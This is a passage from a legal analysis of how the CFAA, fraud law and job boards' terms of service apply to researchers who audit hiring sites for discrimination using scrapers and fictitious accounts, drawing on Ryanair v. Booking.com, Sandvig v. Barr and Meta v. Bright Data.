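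Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, drew a lesson from the case that favors platforms: notice letters remain important because they can revoke authorization to a protected part of a website. A reasonable argument for this advice is that an owner who can give permission can also withdraw it. *Van Buren* concerned a man who was allowed into a database but used it for a forbidden purpose, whereas a letter telling someone to stay out altogether concerns whether that person may enter at all. Kerr's 2016 article offers some support. He thought that getting around an IP address block does not violate the CFAA, but that getting around an account ban might, because the owner has then made a decision about a specific user.

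Critics reply that a letter alone should not make access unauthorized. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com* (2025) describes the group's appeal brief in the case. The group argued that Bryson's rule lets a private company turn reporting into a crime by writing to the reporter, even though anyone could see the same information with a free account. It warned that this would endanger "routine tools of data journalism, including scraping and the use of test accounts", which auditors of job boards also use.

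In an earlier post, *Ryanair v. Booking CFAA Trial Ends with Strangest Possible Outcome*, McCarthy wrote that he was unsure whether *Power Ventures* was still good law after recent decisions. The Ninth Circuit has since discussed *Power Ventures* at length in the Perplexity case without overruling it, so a researcher in California should assume that it still applies.

The critics' argument is strongest when the company only objects in writing. The researcher's password still works and the site still shows the same pages, so it is hard to identify any barrier to access. If the company also closes the account, it has plainly created a barrier, and someone who opens a new account under another name is evading it.

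The Third Circuit had a chance to settle this. Ryanair appealed in 2025 over the $5,000 threshold, and Booking.com asked the court to rule for it on the alternative ground that it had never violated the CFAA. EFF's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025) supported Booking.com. But Humphries reports in *Ryanair and Booking.com reach tickets deal after long legal dispute* (Reuters) that the two companies announced a deal on August 26, 2025 that lets Booking.com resell Ryanair's tickets, and that Ryanair said the deal ended all their open litigation. TipRanks' *Ryanair to end appeal in Booking.com suit, Irish Independent reports* relays an account that the companies dropped the appeal after three US groups supported Booking.com.

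The appeal ended without a ruling on free accounts, so Bryson's view remains one trial judge's opinion. Platforms can cite it, but other judges don't have to follow it.

### Obtaining information

A defendant who accesses a computer without authorization but obtains no information has not violated the CFAA's main provision. Ryanair lost one of its claims before trial for this reason. The payment page contained only what the customer had typed into it, such as a card number, so the travel agencies could not have obtained any information from it.

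Auditors will rarely avoid liability by arguing that they obtained no information, since they visit a site to record what it shows them. Rankings of accountants and lists of recommended jobs are both information.

Two other provisions do not require proof that anyone obtained information, and the jury found against Booking.com under both. One covers unauthorized access that causes damage, meaning any impairment of the "integrity or availability" of data or a system. The other covers defendants who, intending to defraud, obtain something of value through unauthorized access. If they obtain only the use of the computer, that use must be worth more than $5,000 in a year. A job board might sue researchers under the fraud provision for testing it with fictitious accounts, because they deceive the board on purpose. It would still have to show unauthorized access, fraudulent intent and a benefit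 of sufficient value. Ryanair's fraud claim also failed, because Bryson ruled after the trial that it had not proved fraudulent intent.

### The $5,000 loss

Under the CFAA, loss means what a victim reasonably spends on dealing with an offence, such as working out the damage and restoring data, as well as revenue lost because a service was interrupted. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court said this definition focuses on technological harm. A company that merely dislikes what a researcher published about it has not suffered this kind of loss.

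Ryanair's trial shows how hard it can be for even a large company to prove a loss. Ryanair claimed about $177,000 in four categories for the year from March 2022 to February 2023. On July 18, 2024, the jury found for Ryanair and awarded it exactly $5,000, the legal minimum. McCarthy (2025), in *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping*, calls the verdict indefensible because the actual loss was unlikely to equal the minimum exactly, and blames a confusing jury instruction. Judge Bryson overturned the verdict on January 22, 2025.

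| Cost | Claimed | Proved | Why the judge cut it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking customers' identities online | $9,912 | $0 | Ryanair charged customers for the checks |
| Customer service staff | $112,000 | $0 | No evidence of how much time went on problems caused by false data |
| Running Shield | $5,361.67 | At most $2,457.72 | Ryanair had cost figures for only half of the year |
| Fees for the bookings database | $49,234 | $0 | Ryanair paid the same fee however a customer booked |

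The Shield figure is worth working through because a job board would have to do a similar calculation. Hosting the program cost $109,719.68 over the six months for which Ryanair had evidence. About 80% of that went on protecting the payment page, which was the only part of the site that counted as private. Booking.com accounted for 2.8% of the bookings that travel agencies made. Multiplying the three gives

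$109,719.68 × 0.80 × 0.028 = $2,457.72

Estimating the missing months from the others would have raised the total to less than $4,900, which is still too little.

Two parts of this reasoning help researchers. The cost of keeping bots off public pages did not count, because scraping those pages was lawful under the CFAA. Ryanair also had to tie its costs to one defendant. If a board spends $1 million a year defending its private pages against all unwanted traffic, it cannot attribute the whole amount to a team responsible for 0.1% of that traffic. Calculated the same way, the team's share would be $1,000.

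A company can still reach $5,000 if it keeps good records of a specific investigation. Fifty hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour is enough. Bryson told the jury that the cost of a response could count even without technological harm, as long as the response was aimed at such harm, for example by working out how someone got in. Facebook met the threshold against Power Ventures by counting its employees' time. In the Perplexity case, the district judge accepted the hours Amazon's staff had spent building tools to block Comet, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide the issue.

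Other judges have been stricter about which costs can support a claim. In 2024 a district judge in California dismissed a CFAA claim by X, formerly Twitter, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, because the costs X described did not come from technological harm.

The Ryanair decision is worrying for auditors because it treats adding false data to a database as technological harm. Ryanair complained that bookings made through Booking.com arrived with email addresses and payment details that were not the customers' own, and Bryson agreed that adding inaccurate information impairs a database's integrity. Profiles of invented job seekers are also inaccurate information, so if a court found that the researchers had entered without authorization, the cost of finding and removing those profiles could count as loss. Researchers can reduce that cost by deleting the profiles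 when the test ends and being able to give the board a full list of them.

(The $5,000 threshold restricts private lawsuits. A prosecutor does not need it for a basic charge.)

### Applying the test to the accountancy study

In stage one, the university team copies accounting vacancies every night without logging in. This accesses the board's computers and obtains information from them, so the case depends on whether the access was authorized. Because the pages are open to anyone, they have no gate under *hiQ* and Bryson's first Ryanair ruling, and the board cannot create one by sending a letter or blocking the team's IP address. The board would also have trouble proving a loss, because one program that saves a few hundred pages a night costs it very little. The CFAA claim is therefore weak, especially in the western states.

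It would become stronger if the board moved its vacancies behind a login and the team opened an account to follow them.

The team begins stage two by registering accounts for pairs of fictitious accountants and for an employer, then records how the board ranks the candidates. If the board has not objected, the team's best argument is that the board authorized its access by giving it working accounts. The team has broken the board's ban on false identities, but *Power Ventures* holds that breaching a site's terms does not by itself establish liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and *Van Buren* and *Durenleau* support the same conclusion.

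The board's best reply is that it gave accounts to people who do not exist. Bryson's remark about users who lie their way past a verification check supports this reply. So does another part of *BrandTotal*, where the judge held that BrandTotal had violated the CFAA by entering password-protected pages through accounts it had bought or created. Employer accounts carry more legal risk than candidate accounts. Anyone can claim to be an accountant, but a board may ask an employer for proof of identity, and a team that supplies false documents has defeated a check meant to keep it out. The university can avoid this problem by opening the employer account in its own name, although it still creates the fictitious candidates.

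If the board notices the profiles and sends a cease-and-desist letter, *Power Ventures* makes further logged-in collection legally dangerous in the Ninth Circuit. In Delaware, the team would face Bryson's ruling, which other judges there do not have to follow. Elsewhere, the team could argue, as critics do, that any member of the public can still open an account, but it would have to pay to litigate an unsettled question. The cost of the board's engineers' time tracing the profiles would also count toward the $5,000 loss threshold.

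The team could stop there and analyse three weeks of rankings. If the board instead closes the accounts and the team opens new ones under different names, the team will have evaded the board's decision to shut it out and will have almost no argument that its access was authorized.

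## Sandvig v. Barr and the criminal risk of fictitious accounts

In June 2016, two professors who audit job boards joined other researchers and a news publisher in suing the US government over the CFAA. They wanted a federal court in Washington, D.C., to rule that prosecutors could not charge them for testing websites with fictitious accounts. No job board had sent them a cease-and-desist letter, and no prosecutor had threatened them. In 2020 the judge agreed that their research would not be a crime under the CFAA, but he did not forbid prosecutors from charging them.

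They sued the Attorney General, so the case changed its name when the office changed hands, from *Sandvig v. Sessions* to *Sandvig v. Barr*.

### The plan to test hiring sites

Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to know whether hiring sites' ranking software treats people differently by race, gender or age. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described their plan in *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018). They would first use software to copy the profiles of a random sample of real job seekers, to learn who uses the site. They would then register as fictitious employers, search for candidates and record the rankings. Finally, they would create fictitious job seekers, have them apply for fictitious jobs and compare their rankings.

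This last step would involve almost no real people. The job titles would include the words "this is not a real job, do not apply", and the researchers would delete the accounts and jobs when they finished. They later promised to label the fictitious job seekers as well. Such labels limit what a study can measure, since no employer will call a candidate whose profile is marked as fictitious. Labels matter less in a test of ranking software, as long as every profile has the same one.

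Two other plaintiffs, Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan and Karrie Karahalios of the University of Illinois, wanted to have programs browse housing sites the way members of a particular race tend to, and record which properties the sites showed each program. The remaining plaintiff, First Look Media Works, which publishes the news site The Intercept, wanted to investigate companies' algorithms.

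All the hiring sites Mislove and Wilson meant to study banned fictitious accounts, and most banned crawling. The plaintiffs also alleged that some websites' terms forbid disparaging the site or require permission to use it for research.

### The constitutional claims

For most of the case, the plaintiffs accepted the government's view that breaching a website's terms could violate the CFAA, but argued that the statute was unconstitutional on that reading. They mainly claimed that it violated the First Amendment by punishing harmless false statements and the recording of public information. They also said it kept people from taking evidence of discrimination to courts and Congress, was too vague to give fair warning, and let private companies write criminal law.

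One early result of the suit was the release of an internal policy on CFAA charges that federal prosecutors had followed since 2014. The Justice Department published it in October 2016, explaining in *Department Releases Intake and Charging Policy for Computer Crime Matters* that it had just shared the document in litigation. The Intercept's *Justice Department Releases Guidelines on Controversial Anti-Hacking Law* (2016) credited this lawsuit, in which its own publisher was a plaintiff. The policy was not very reassuring, because it said only that prosecution "may not be warranted" if someone had done nothing more than breach a website's terms.

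### The 2018 ruling

The government asked Bates to dismiss the case, and on March 30, 2018, he dismissed most of it, but his reasoning helped the researchers. He read the CFAA as restricting which information a person accesses, not why they want it or how they collect it. On that reading, scraping a page that anyone can open is only a way of using information the researcher may already see. Bates compared it to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. Using a bot did not change his conclusion, because a bot is a tool of a person who could have read the same pages by hand.

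Bates thought fictitious accounts were an exception and would violate the statute, because they let Mislove and Wilson see information that a site reserves for account holders and tailors to each of them. Orin Kerr had argued years earlier that a login page that accepts any username and password is not a real barrier. Bates replied in a footnote that people with accounts still see things that other visitors can't.

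Bates had decided that this part of the plan was a crime, so he had to consider whether the First Amendment protected it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court had struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours. Bates read that case to mean that a lie has some protection unless the speaker uses it to commit fraud or gain something of value. He also treated the public internet as a public forum, like a street or a park, so the government had to show that the law closely fit its purpose. The government said the purpose was to prevent digital theft and trespass. Bates let the claim continue because the government had no evidence at that stage that prosecuting people for harmless false accounts would serve that purpose.

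The other claims failed largely because the judge had read the statute narrowly. A law that covered only access was not too broad or too vague, and it did not let websites turn any rule they liked into a crime.

The free-speech claim survived a motion to dismiss, but Bates never held that auditors have a constitutional right to open fictitious accounts. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the claim is plausible.

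### Why the researchers could sue before anyone charged them

Both sides then gathered evidence and asked for judgment without a trial. Bates ruled on March 27, 2020. The ACLU, whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, has posted his opinion online. He first had to decide whether Mislove and Wilson had standing. To challenge a law that restricts speech before being arrested, people must intend to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the statute arguably forbids, and they must face a credible threat of prosecution.

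The government argued that Wilson and Mislove had no real plans, quoting their own testimony that they had no "concrete plans". Wilson explained that he had meant they had no software, timetable or assigned students. He had already obtained funding and approval from the university's institutional review board. He and Mislove had also named LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo as sites where they might give false information. Bates found this sufficient. The government objected in a reply brief that the clearest of Wilson's steps belonged to another project, but Bates said the government had not clearly explained how the two projects differed.

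The researchers testified that they did not personally fear prosecution, and they had run such tests before. Bates answered that a threat can be credible even if the person facing it is not afraid. Mislove also testified that he worried about future work and that the risk of exposing his students to prosecution weighed heavily on him.

The government had brought similar charges before, but never against researchers like these. In *United States v. Drew* (2009), prosecutors charged a woman who had used a false Myspace account to bully her daughter's teenage classmate. The jury acquitted her of the felony, and the judge threw out a misdemeanour conviction based on her breach of Myspace's terms. In *United States v. Lowson* (2010), they charged ticket resellers who had broken Ticketmaster's terms and also bypassed its technical defences. In 2018, Bates acknowledged that both cases involved harmful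 conduct but still thought they made the researchers' fear of prosecution reasonable.

The Justice Department could have ended the argument by promising not to prosecute, but it did not. John Lynch, who ran its computer crime section, said he did not expect the department to bring charges over such harmless research, though when asked under oath, he would not call a prosecution impossible. Judge Bates quoted a Supreme Court opinion that the Constitution does not leave people "at the mercy of noblesse oblige".

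The judge found it harder to decide whether the dispute was ready for a court. The sites could change their terms, and nobody knew how many accounts the study would need. But LinkedIn, Glassdoor and Monster had given the government statements about their rules on false accounts, which helped persuade him that the conflict was real.

### How Bates read the statute in 2020

Bates divided the internet into public areas, where nobody needs authorization, and private areas, where the owner requires permission. He then had to decide what counts as requiring permission. The government argued that a homepage notice making further access conditional on a single term of service would be enough.

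Bates rejected the reading that would make it a crime to violate a website's terms of service. He reasoned that these terms are long, change often and sometimes sit behind a link at the bottom of a page, so they give users poor warning that breaking them is a crime. Letting companies define crimes through their terms would also turn "each webmaster into his own legislature". Because the statute's text and history did not settle the question, the rule of lenity called for the narrower reading. That reading also let him avoid deciding whether a broad one would violate the First Amendment.

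Bates concluded that a person enters without authorization only by getting past an "authentication gate", a term he took from Kerr. A password is a gate if it checks that the user is the person with rights to the information. Mislove and Wilson would not be bypassing a gate, because they would log in with usernames and passwords they had created for their own test accounts and would pay any fee a site charged. Bates reached the same result on "exceeds authorized access", for mostly the same reasons.

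This reverses what Bates had written about fictitious accounts two years earlier. He said only that he had reflected further and had seen more evidence about the sites' terms. In an example EFF gives, the government's reading would have made it a federal crime for a researcher to register under a false first name on a job site with a real-name policy.

Judge Bates's 2020 opinion is weakest on what a login requirement checks. In *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA*, Eric Goldman notes that the researchers would hold genuine login details that the sites had issued because of false registrations. He asks what defines what a person may do behind a login screen if the terms of service don't. Judge Bryson's later view in the Ryanair case, that someone who lies to get past a site's checks may lack authorization, is hard to reconcile with Bates's result, at least for sites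 that verify something about their users.

Once Bates had decided the research was legal under the CFAA, he had no reason to decide whether the Constitution protected it. He dismissed the case as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute.

### How much protection the ruling gives

The judge accepted the researchers' argument but did not grant them a court order. The ACLU described the result as "just one judge's opinion", and its clients appealed because the government could still prosecute them if it disagreed with the judge. A prosecutor in Texas or California could ask a local judge to read the statute differently.

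Bates also left open two questions that matter to auditors of job boards. One is whether using borrowed or false business details for an employer account would violate the CFAA. Emails from July 2016 showed that Wilson had once used borrowed business information to authenticate himself on CareerBuilder. When Bates asked for clarification, both researchers promised that their future work would not use real businesses' details, such as licence information, so he did not decide the question. A team that invents a company to get past a board's employer checks therefore can't rely on his opinion.

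Bates also declined to say whether a cease-and-desist letter would revoke authorization, because none had arrived. Goldman slightly overstates the ruling when he writes that the court thinks letters can make public spaces nonpublic, since Bates only raised the possibility. But he reasonably concludes that criminal liability might return with the first letter, and he would not volunteer for the research team unless the target websites cooperated.

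The court read the statute to cover only people who bypass an access restriction, so the ruling does not depend on how careful Mislove and Wilson were. Their labels and their promise to delete the accounts would have mattered mainly to the First Amendment claim, which rested on the harmlessness of the research. A researcher who left out the labels could still cite the 2020 opinion.

A job board can still sue a researcher despite the opinion. Bates wrote that breaking a site's terms might have consequences under federal and state laws other than the CFAA, and Goldman lists breach of contract among the likely claims. If a board sued under the CFAA, the researcher could at least cite Bates's reading of it.

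### The appeal and Van Buren

The appeals court never ruled on the appeal. In April 2020 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Van Buren*, and the plaintiffs asked the appeals court to wait. The ACLU filed a Supreme Court brief that cited *Sandvig* throughout and argued that civil rights testing has to be possible online. After the Court ruled against the government in June 2021, the plaintiffs dropped their appeal, saying the decision had confirmed their victory.

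*Van Buren* left open whether a contract alone can make access unauthorized, so it is not quite the general ruling on terms of service that the *Sandvig* plaintiffs wanted.

### The 2022 charging policy

The Department of Justice replaced its 2014 policy with a much firmer one on May 19, 2022. The department announced that neither creating fictional accounts on hiring websites nor breaking an access restriction in a site's terms is enough by itself for federal charges. It described these as hypothetical violations that had worried some courts and commentators. The hiring-site example probably comes from *Sandvig*.

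Under the policy in the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, a charge of exceeding authorized access requires a computer whose areas are divided by code or configuration, not only by contract. The defendant must have entered an area that was closed to them in all circumstances, and must have known the facts that made the access unauthorized. A charge of access "without authorization" requires that nobody with the power to give permission had given it. A researcher with a working account can argue that the job board gave permission.

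Prosecutors must also consult the department's computer crime section before bringing charges. If that section advises against charging an auditor with exceeding authorized access, prosecutors need approval from the office of the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-highest official.

The policy leaves some gaps. Its protection for people who break terms of service expressly includes sites that let users register, free or for a fee, "without human intervention". A job board whose staff review each new employer by hand may not fit that description. The passage on fictional hiring accounts has no such limit, but it only rules out the theory that breaking the contract automatically ended the user's permission. It doesn't cover forged documents, and its exception for people who continue after a cease-and-desist letter is close to the risk Goldman warned about in 2020.

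### Whether an audit is security research

Much of the publicity in 2022 concerned a different part of the policy, which tells prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to make that class of devices or services, or their users, safer or more secure.

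A discrimination audit could meet most of this. Mislove and Wilson designed their study to avoid harm, and one could argue that exposing a biased ranking makes a job board safer for its users. The first part is harder to meet, because software that ranks women below equally qualified men may be working exactly as its designers built it, and nobody has broken into anything. Calling that a security flaw stretches the term's ordinary meaning, and "solely" leaves little room for a study with a second purpose. An audit that looked for a way to see other users' private résumés would fit much better.

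An auditor should therefore rely on the passages about terms of service and fictional accounts and treat the security research factor as a backup argument.

### Whether the policy still stands

The policy was still in the prosecutors' manual in May 2026, marked as last updated in May 2022. The charging rules are the same as when the Department of Justice first issued them, and the only visible change is to some cross-references in a passage on national security cases. The department has archived its 2022 press release with a warning that the information may be out of date, but that doesn't repeal the policy.

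The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy took effect the day the department announced it, and a replacement could do the same. Defendants can't enforce the policy in court, and federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges. A later Attorney General could therefore withdraw it and consider charges over an audit that researchers carried out while relying on it.

The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer crime laws. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Limits Application of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* cites the case of a St. Louis newspaper reporter who found in 2021 that a Missouri state website exposed the Social Security numbers of more than 100,000 school employees. The governor's office began investigating the reporter for unauthorized access. Even if the policy had existed then, it would not have stopped a state prosecution.

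### Fraud charges

The rulings and the charging policy concern the CFAA, but other federal crimes involve lying. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) argue that researchers have paid too little attention to these crimes. The paper grew out of a planned study of age-verification systems. The team worked with a legal clinic to avoid any unauthorized access, then found that fraud law was the bigger obstacle.

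The broadest of these crimes is wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with up to one year for a basic first offence under the CFAA. Prosecutors must show a material deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communications, and a scheme to deprive the victim of money or property. Fictitious accounts clearly involve deception and the internet, so the dispute would be over whether the deception was material, whether the researcher intended to defraud, and whether the scheme would deprive the victim of money or property.

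The property requirement protects researchers less than it seems to, because the Supreme Court held in 1987 that a company's confidential business information can count as property. A researcher who earns nothing from a study could therefore still face a fraud charge. A job board's claim that its rankings are confidential would be hard to believe, though, because it shows them to any employer with an account. Paying the normal price for access, as Xiao and colleagues recommend and as Mislove and Wilson planned to do, removes the accusation that the researcher stole a subscription. Payment may not be a complete defence, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that someone who uses a material lie to obtain money or property can be guilty even without intending the victim any financial loss.

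Intent is probably the auditor's best defence. In *Desnick v. ABC* (1995), eye surgeons sued a television network over undercover reporting, and a federal appeals court rejected the fraud claim partly because the only scheme was one "to expose publicly any bad practices". That was a civil case, and courts have sometimes ruled against undercover reporters. It is also unclear how fraud law applies when a researcher deceives software rather than a person. Prosecutors treated deceiving software as fraud in their case against Aaron Swartz, an activist who had bulk-downloaded articles from the academic database JSTOR while changing his computer's network addresses, but the case never reached trial.

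A wire fraud case against a job-board auditor would be weak on these facts. Fake identity documents pose a more serious risk because separate federal laws punish making and using them, and some boards ask employers for identification. Xiao and colleagues also point out that the risk falls unevenly within a research team. A tenured professor can probably survive an investigation that ends without charges, while a graduate student on a visa could lose the right to stay in the country if convicted of fraud.

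## When terms of service bind a researcher and what a breach costs

A job board that cannot win under the CFAA can still sue for breach of contract. It has to show that the researcher agreed to the terms and broke them, and that the law gives it a remedy, but it does not have to prove unauthorized access, a $5,000 loss or bad intent. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls contract the primary legal tool for companies seeking to control scraping of public pages, because *Van Buren* and *hiQ* narrowed the CFAA.

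### What four job boards forbid

LinkedIn, Indeed, ZipRecruiter and Glassdoor all forbid scraping and restrict the use of invented people or jobs. They revise their terms often. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, has captured ten versions of Indeed's.

ConductAtlas dates LinkedIn's User Agreement to November 3, 2025. ZipRecruiter's scraping clause appears in ConductAtlas' *AI and Web Scraping Prohibition*, and ZipRecruiter's own *Job Posting Rules* contains its rule on vacancies. Glassdoor's *Terms of Use* (2025) is the version for its UK site.

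| Board | Date of terms | Scraping | Invented people or jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | November 3, 2025 | No software to "scrape the Services or otherwise copy profiles and other data" | One account per person, in a real name |
| Indeed | July 7, 2026 | No "bots, scrapers, spiders, AI or Agentic AI" without written permission | No "false or fake information" and no fake accounts |
| ZipRecruiter | May 5, 2026 | No scraping "by automated, manual, or other non-automated means" | Each posting must be "a real and current job opening" |
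| Glassdoor | November 19, 2025 | No software to "scrape, strip, or mine data" without written permission | No accounts "under false or fraudulent pretenses" |

Two of these contracts have since changed. ZipRecruiter split its terms by region on July 21, 2026, and ConductAtlas lists a version dated August 11. Indeed issued new terms on September 29, and the changes ConductAtlas describes concern child labour law and demographic data.

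Some of these terms are very broad. Read literally, ZipRecruiter's ban on "manual" scraping would forbid a researcher from copying vacancies into a notebook. LinkedIn's clause, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, covers people who "develop" or "support" scraping tools and names browser plugins. A study that collects recommended jobs through volunteers' browser extensions would therefore breach LinkedIn's terms, even if the researchers have a good defence under the CFAA.

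Indeed's and Glassdoor's rules of conduct make no exception for research, but Indeed lets software crawl its site "solely as outlined in our robots.txt file". That file sets out which pages software may open, so a team that follows it can argue that Indeed gave permission. Indeed also offers data from Hiring Lab, its economic research arm, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit. That data may be enough for a study of hiring trends, but it does not show how the site treats individual candidates.

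Indeed reserves the right to run tests of its own without telling users, including by sending employers test applications.

### How a visitor agrees to a contract

Many websites make people click "I agree" before they can open an account. Courts generally enforce these "clickwrap" agreements, even against people who did not read them. In *BrandTotal*, the browser extension's passive recording did not violate the CFAA, but Meta still won its claim that BrandTotal had broken its contract by collecting data automatically, as Ropes & Gray notes.

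Other sites only link to their terms and state that anyone who uses the site accepts them. Courts are reluctant to enforce such terms, known as browsewrap, unless the visitor knew about them or should have noticed them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that a link on every page was not enough by itself, even close to the buttons a customer had to click. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the same court required reasonably conspicuous notice and an action, such as ticking a box, that clearly shows agreement.

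Signing up for a job board does not always bind a researcher to its terms. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a notice told customers that they accepted the terms by "signing up", but the button said "Continue". The Ninth Circuit held that clicking it did not clearly show agreement. Researchers should keep screenshots of each registration page, because the exact words on a button can decide whether a contract exists.

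All three were consumer cases in which a company wanted to force its customers into arbitration. Judges may be less sympathetic to an organisation that visits a site thousands of times and knows its terms. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio, a web-hosting company, used software to query a database of domain names every day. The terms appeared only after each answer, and Verio argued that it had never agreed to them. The federal appeals court in New York compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day and sees the price only on the way out. Such a person can't claim to be unaware of the price after the first visit.

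A cease-and-desist letter can also give notice. In *Southwest Airlines v. Kiwi.com* (2021), a Texas district judge found that a travel agency had probably accepted the airline's terms by continuing to scrape fares after the airline sent it letters about those terms. Other judges do not have to follow this ruling, but it is a concern for researchers because Indeed's contract with US users chooses Texas law.

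One can reasonably object to these two rulings that knowing someone has offered a contract is different from accepting it, and that a researcher who answers "we do not agree" has clearly refused. The court in *Verio* treated continued use as acceptance anyway, because the visitor takes a benefit while knowing what the owner wants in return. The objection seems stronger for pages that the public can read without anyone's permission, but a research team could not count on a judge accepting it.

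A research team that carefully studies a job board's terms before it starts, and quotes them in its application to the university's ethics board, creates good evidence, which could be used against it, that it knew about them. Ropes & Gray also cites recent scholarship arguing that a robots.txt file could serve as notice, or even form a contract with a crawler's operator.

### Whether the terms cover logged-out collection

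*Meta v. Bright Data* is the main ruling on scraping public pages without logging in. Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells web data, had opened Facebook and Instagram accounts for its own marketing and also sold data from both sites. It accepted Meta's terms when it opened the accounts, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta v. Bright Data Ruling Has Important Implications for Webscraping Activities*. Meta sued in January 2023, and a year later Judge Edward Chen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against it on the contract claim.

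*Facebook suffers big loss in lawsuit against data scraping company* (2024) reports that Bright Data conceded that the terms had bound it while it had accounts. The parties disputed the scope of those terms, which barred users from collecting data "using automated means". According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection*, Meta argued that anyone who visits Facebook uses it, because each visit sends a request to Meta's equipment.

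Chen instead read the terms as covering what account holders do while logged in. Meta had to show that Bright Data scraped while logged in, and Courthouse News quotes his finding that Meta had not presented enough evidence. Bright Data's marketing accounts did not change the result because the scraping was "unrelated to the purpose of its accounts", as Chen put it in a passage quoted in *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog.

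Meta also argued that its ban on scraping continued after Bright Data closed its accounts. Chen held that such a permanent ban was unenforceable, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. He added that people who have never subscribed to Meta's services "do not see the Terms and cannot be bound thereby".

The ruling left Meta free to amend its complaint and pursue a claim that Bright Data had interfered with Meta's contracts, as MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scraping Public Data* reports. Meta dropped the case the next month, so no appeals court reviewed Chen's reasoning.

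Much of that reasoning depends on Meta's wording, and other companies' terms can differ. Indeed's contract begins "By accessing or using any part of our Site" and defines a user as "any party that accesses or uses the Site", which would be hard to read as covering only people who have logged in. LinkedIn's agreement also covers visitors without accounts.

A researcher who has never had an Indeed account can still argue that she did not agree to its terms. One who opened an account years ago to look for work is in a weaker position, because she may have accepted a contract that expressly covers logged-out visits. Closing the account may not end that contract, because Indeed says users can end it by closing their account "and ceasing to use the Site". If she continued to scrape, she would have to rely on Chen's view that a site cannot permanently ban a former user from scraping.

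### How hiQ broke LinkedIn's agreement

Chen had also decided hiQ's contract dispute with LinkedIn. hiQ had agreed to LinkedIn's terms, scraped public profiles, and paid contractors who logged in under false identities to check its data. In November 2022, after hiQ's earlier success on the CFAA, Chen held that the terms' bans on scraping and false profiles were enforceable and that hiQ had breached them.

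He did not give LinkedIn a full victory, however. Morgan Lewis' *LinkedIn v. hiQ* explains that the two sides still disputed the facts behind hiQ's defences of waiver (that LinkedIn knowingly gave up its right to object) and estoppel (that LinkedIn's behaviour led hiQ to believe it would not object). These defences were at least plausible because LinkedIn employees had attended hiQ's conferences well before LinkedIn sent its cease-and-desist letter in 2017.

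A platform's assurances could help researchers. One platform told Urman and colleagues that it did not mind scraping. If a platform says this and later sues, it will have trouble explaining why the researchers should not have believed it. But an oral assurance is hard to prove years later, and terms of service often say that a company does not lose its rights by failing to enforce them.

hiQ and Bright Data both scraped public pages, and the same judge held only one of them in breach. The best explanation is probably the difference between the two contracts, since LinkedIn's agreement was written to reach visitors and Chen read Meta's as covering logged-in use. A researcher should therefore read *Bright Data* as a ruling on one company's terms, and check whether a job board's terms resemble Meta's or LinkedIn's.

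LinkedIn and hiQ settled in December 2022. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and an injunction that effectively ended its ability to scrape LinkedIn. The parties agreed to these terms, so the settlement set no precedent on damages for a breach. LinkedIn had shown that summer that hiQ no longer had an ongoing business, so the judgment may have been worth much less than $500,000 to LinkedIn.

### What a breach can cost

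Contract damages are meant to put the board in the position it would have been in if the researcher had kept the agreement. For most audits the damages are small, since serving a few hundred page requests a night costs a large job board very little. If the researcher paid for an employer account, the board received money it would not otherwise have had.

Fictitious candidates can cause more measurable harm if they apply for jobs. Employers may pay Indeed based on the clicks or applications their advertisements receive, and the site's rules forbid "fraudulent or otherwise invalid" clicks or applications. If an employer pays for 50 applications from fictitious candidates and Indeed refunds it, the refund is a documented loss for Indeed. The accountancy study avoids this because its candidates are ranked in searches but never apply.

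A board may instead want compensation for bad publicity, since a finding of discrimination could drive customers away. It would be hard to claim this loss as damage from scraping, because the customers would have left over the study's findings. X made a similar claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate and lost in the district court.

Some companies avoid having to prove their losses by fixing the amount owed for a breach in the contract, which lawyers call a liquidated damages clause. In 2024, X added one that charges $15,000 per million posts to anyone who breaches its terms and views more than a million posts within 24 hours. Courts enforce these clauses if the amount is a reasonable estimate of harm that would be hard to calculate, but not if it is a penalty. Indeed's and Glassdoor's rules on scraping do not set an amount. The 2018 audit of résumé search engines included 855,000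 candidates, which would have been below X's threshold if each counted as one post.

Legal fees could easily exceed the damages. Each side normally pays its own lawyers in the United States, but Indeed's terms require users who breach the contract to cover its losses and legal costs, including in "direct claims". The arbitration clause in the same terms conflicts with this, since it has each side pay its own lawyers unless a claim is frivolous or brought for an improper purpose. A researcher would argue that the arbitration clause controls because it is more specific. Glassdoor's equivalent term covers only claims by third parties, but it expressly includes claims related to false information about a user's identity or employment history. An employer who wasted time interviewing an invented candidate could bring such a claim.

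ZipRecruiter and Glassdoor limit what they can owe a user, but not what the user might owe them. ZipRecruiter's limit is $10 or three months' payments, whichever is less, according to ConductAtlas' *ZipRecruiter Terms of Use*. Glassdoor's is $100.

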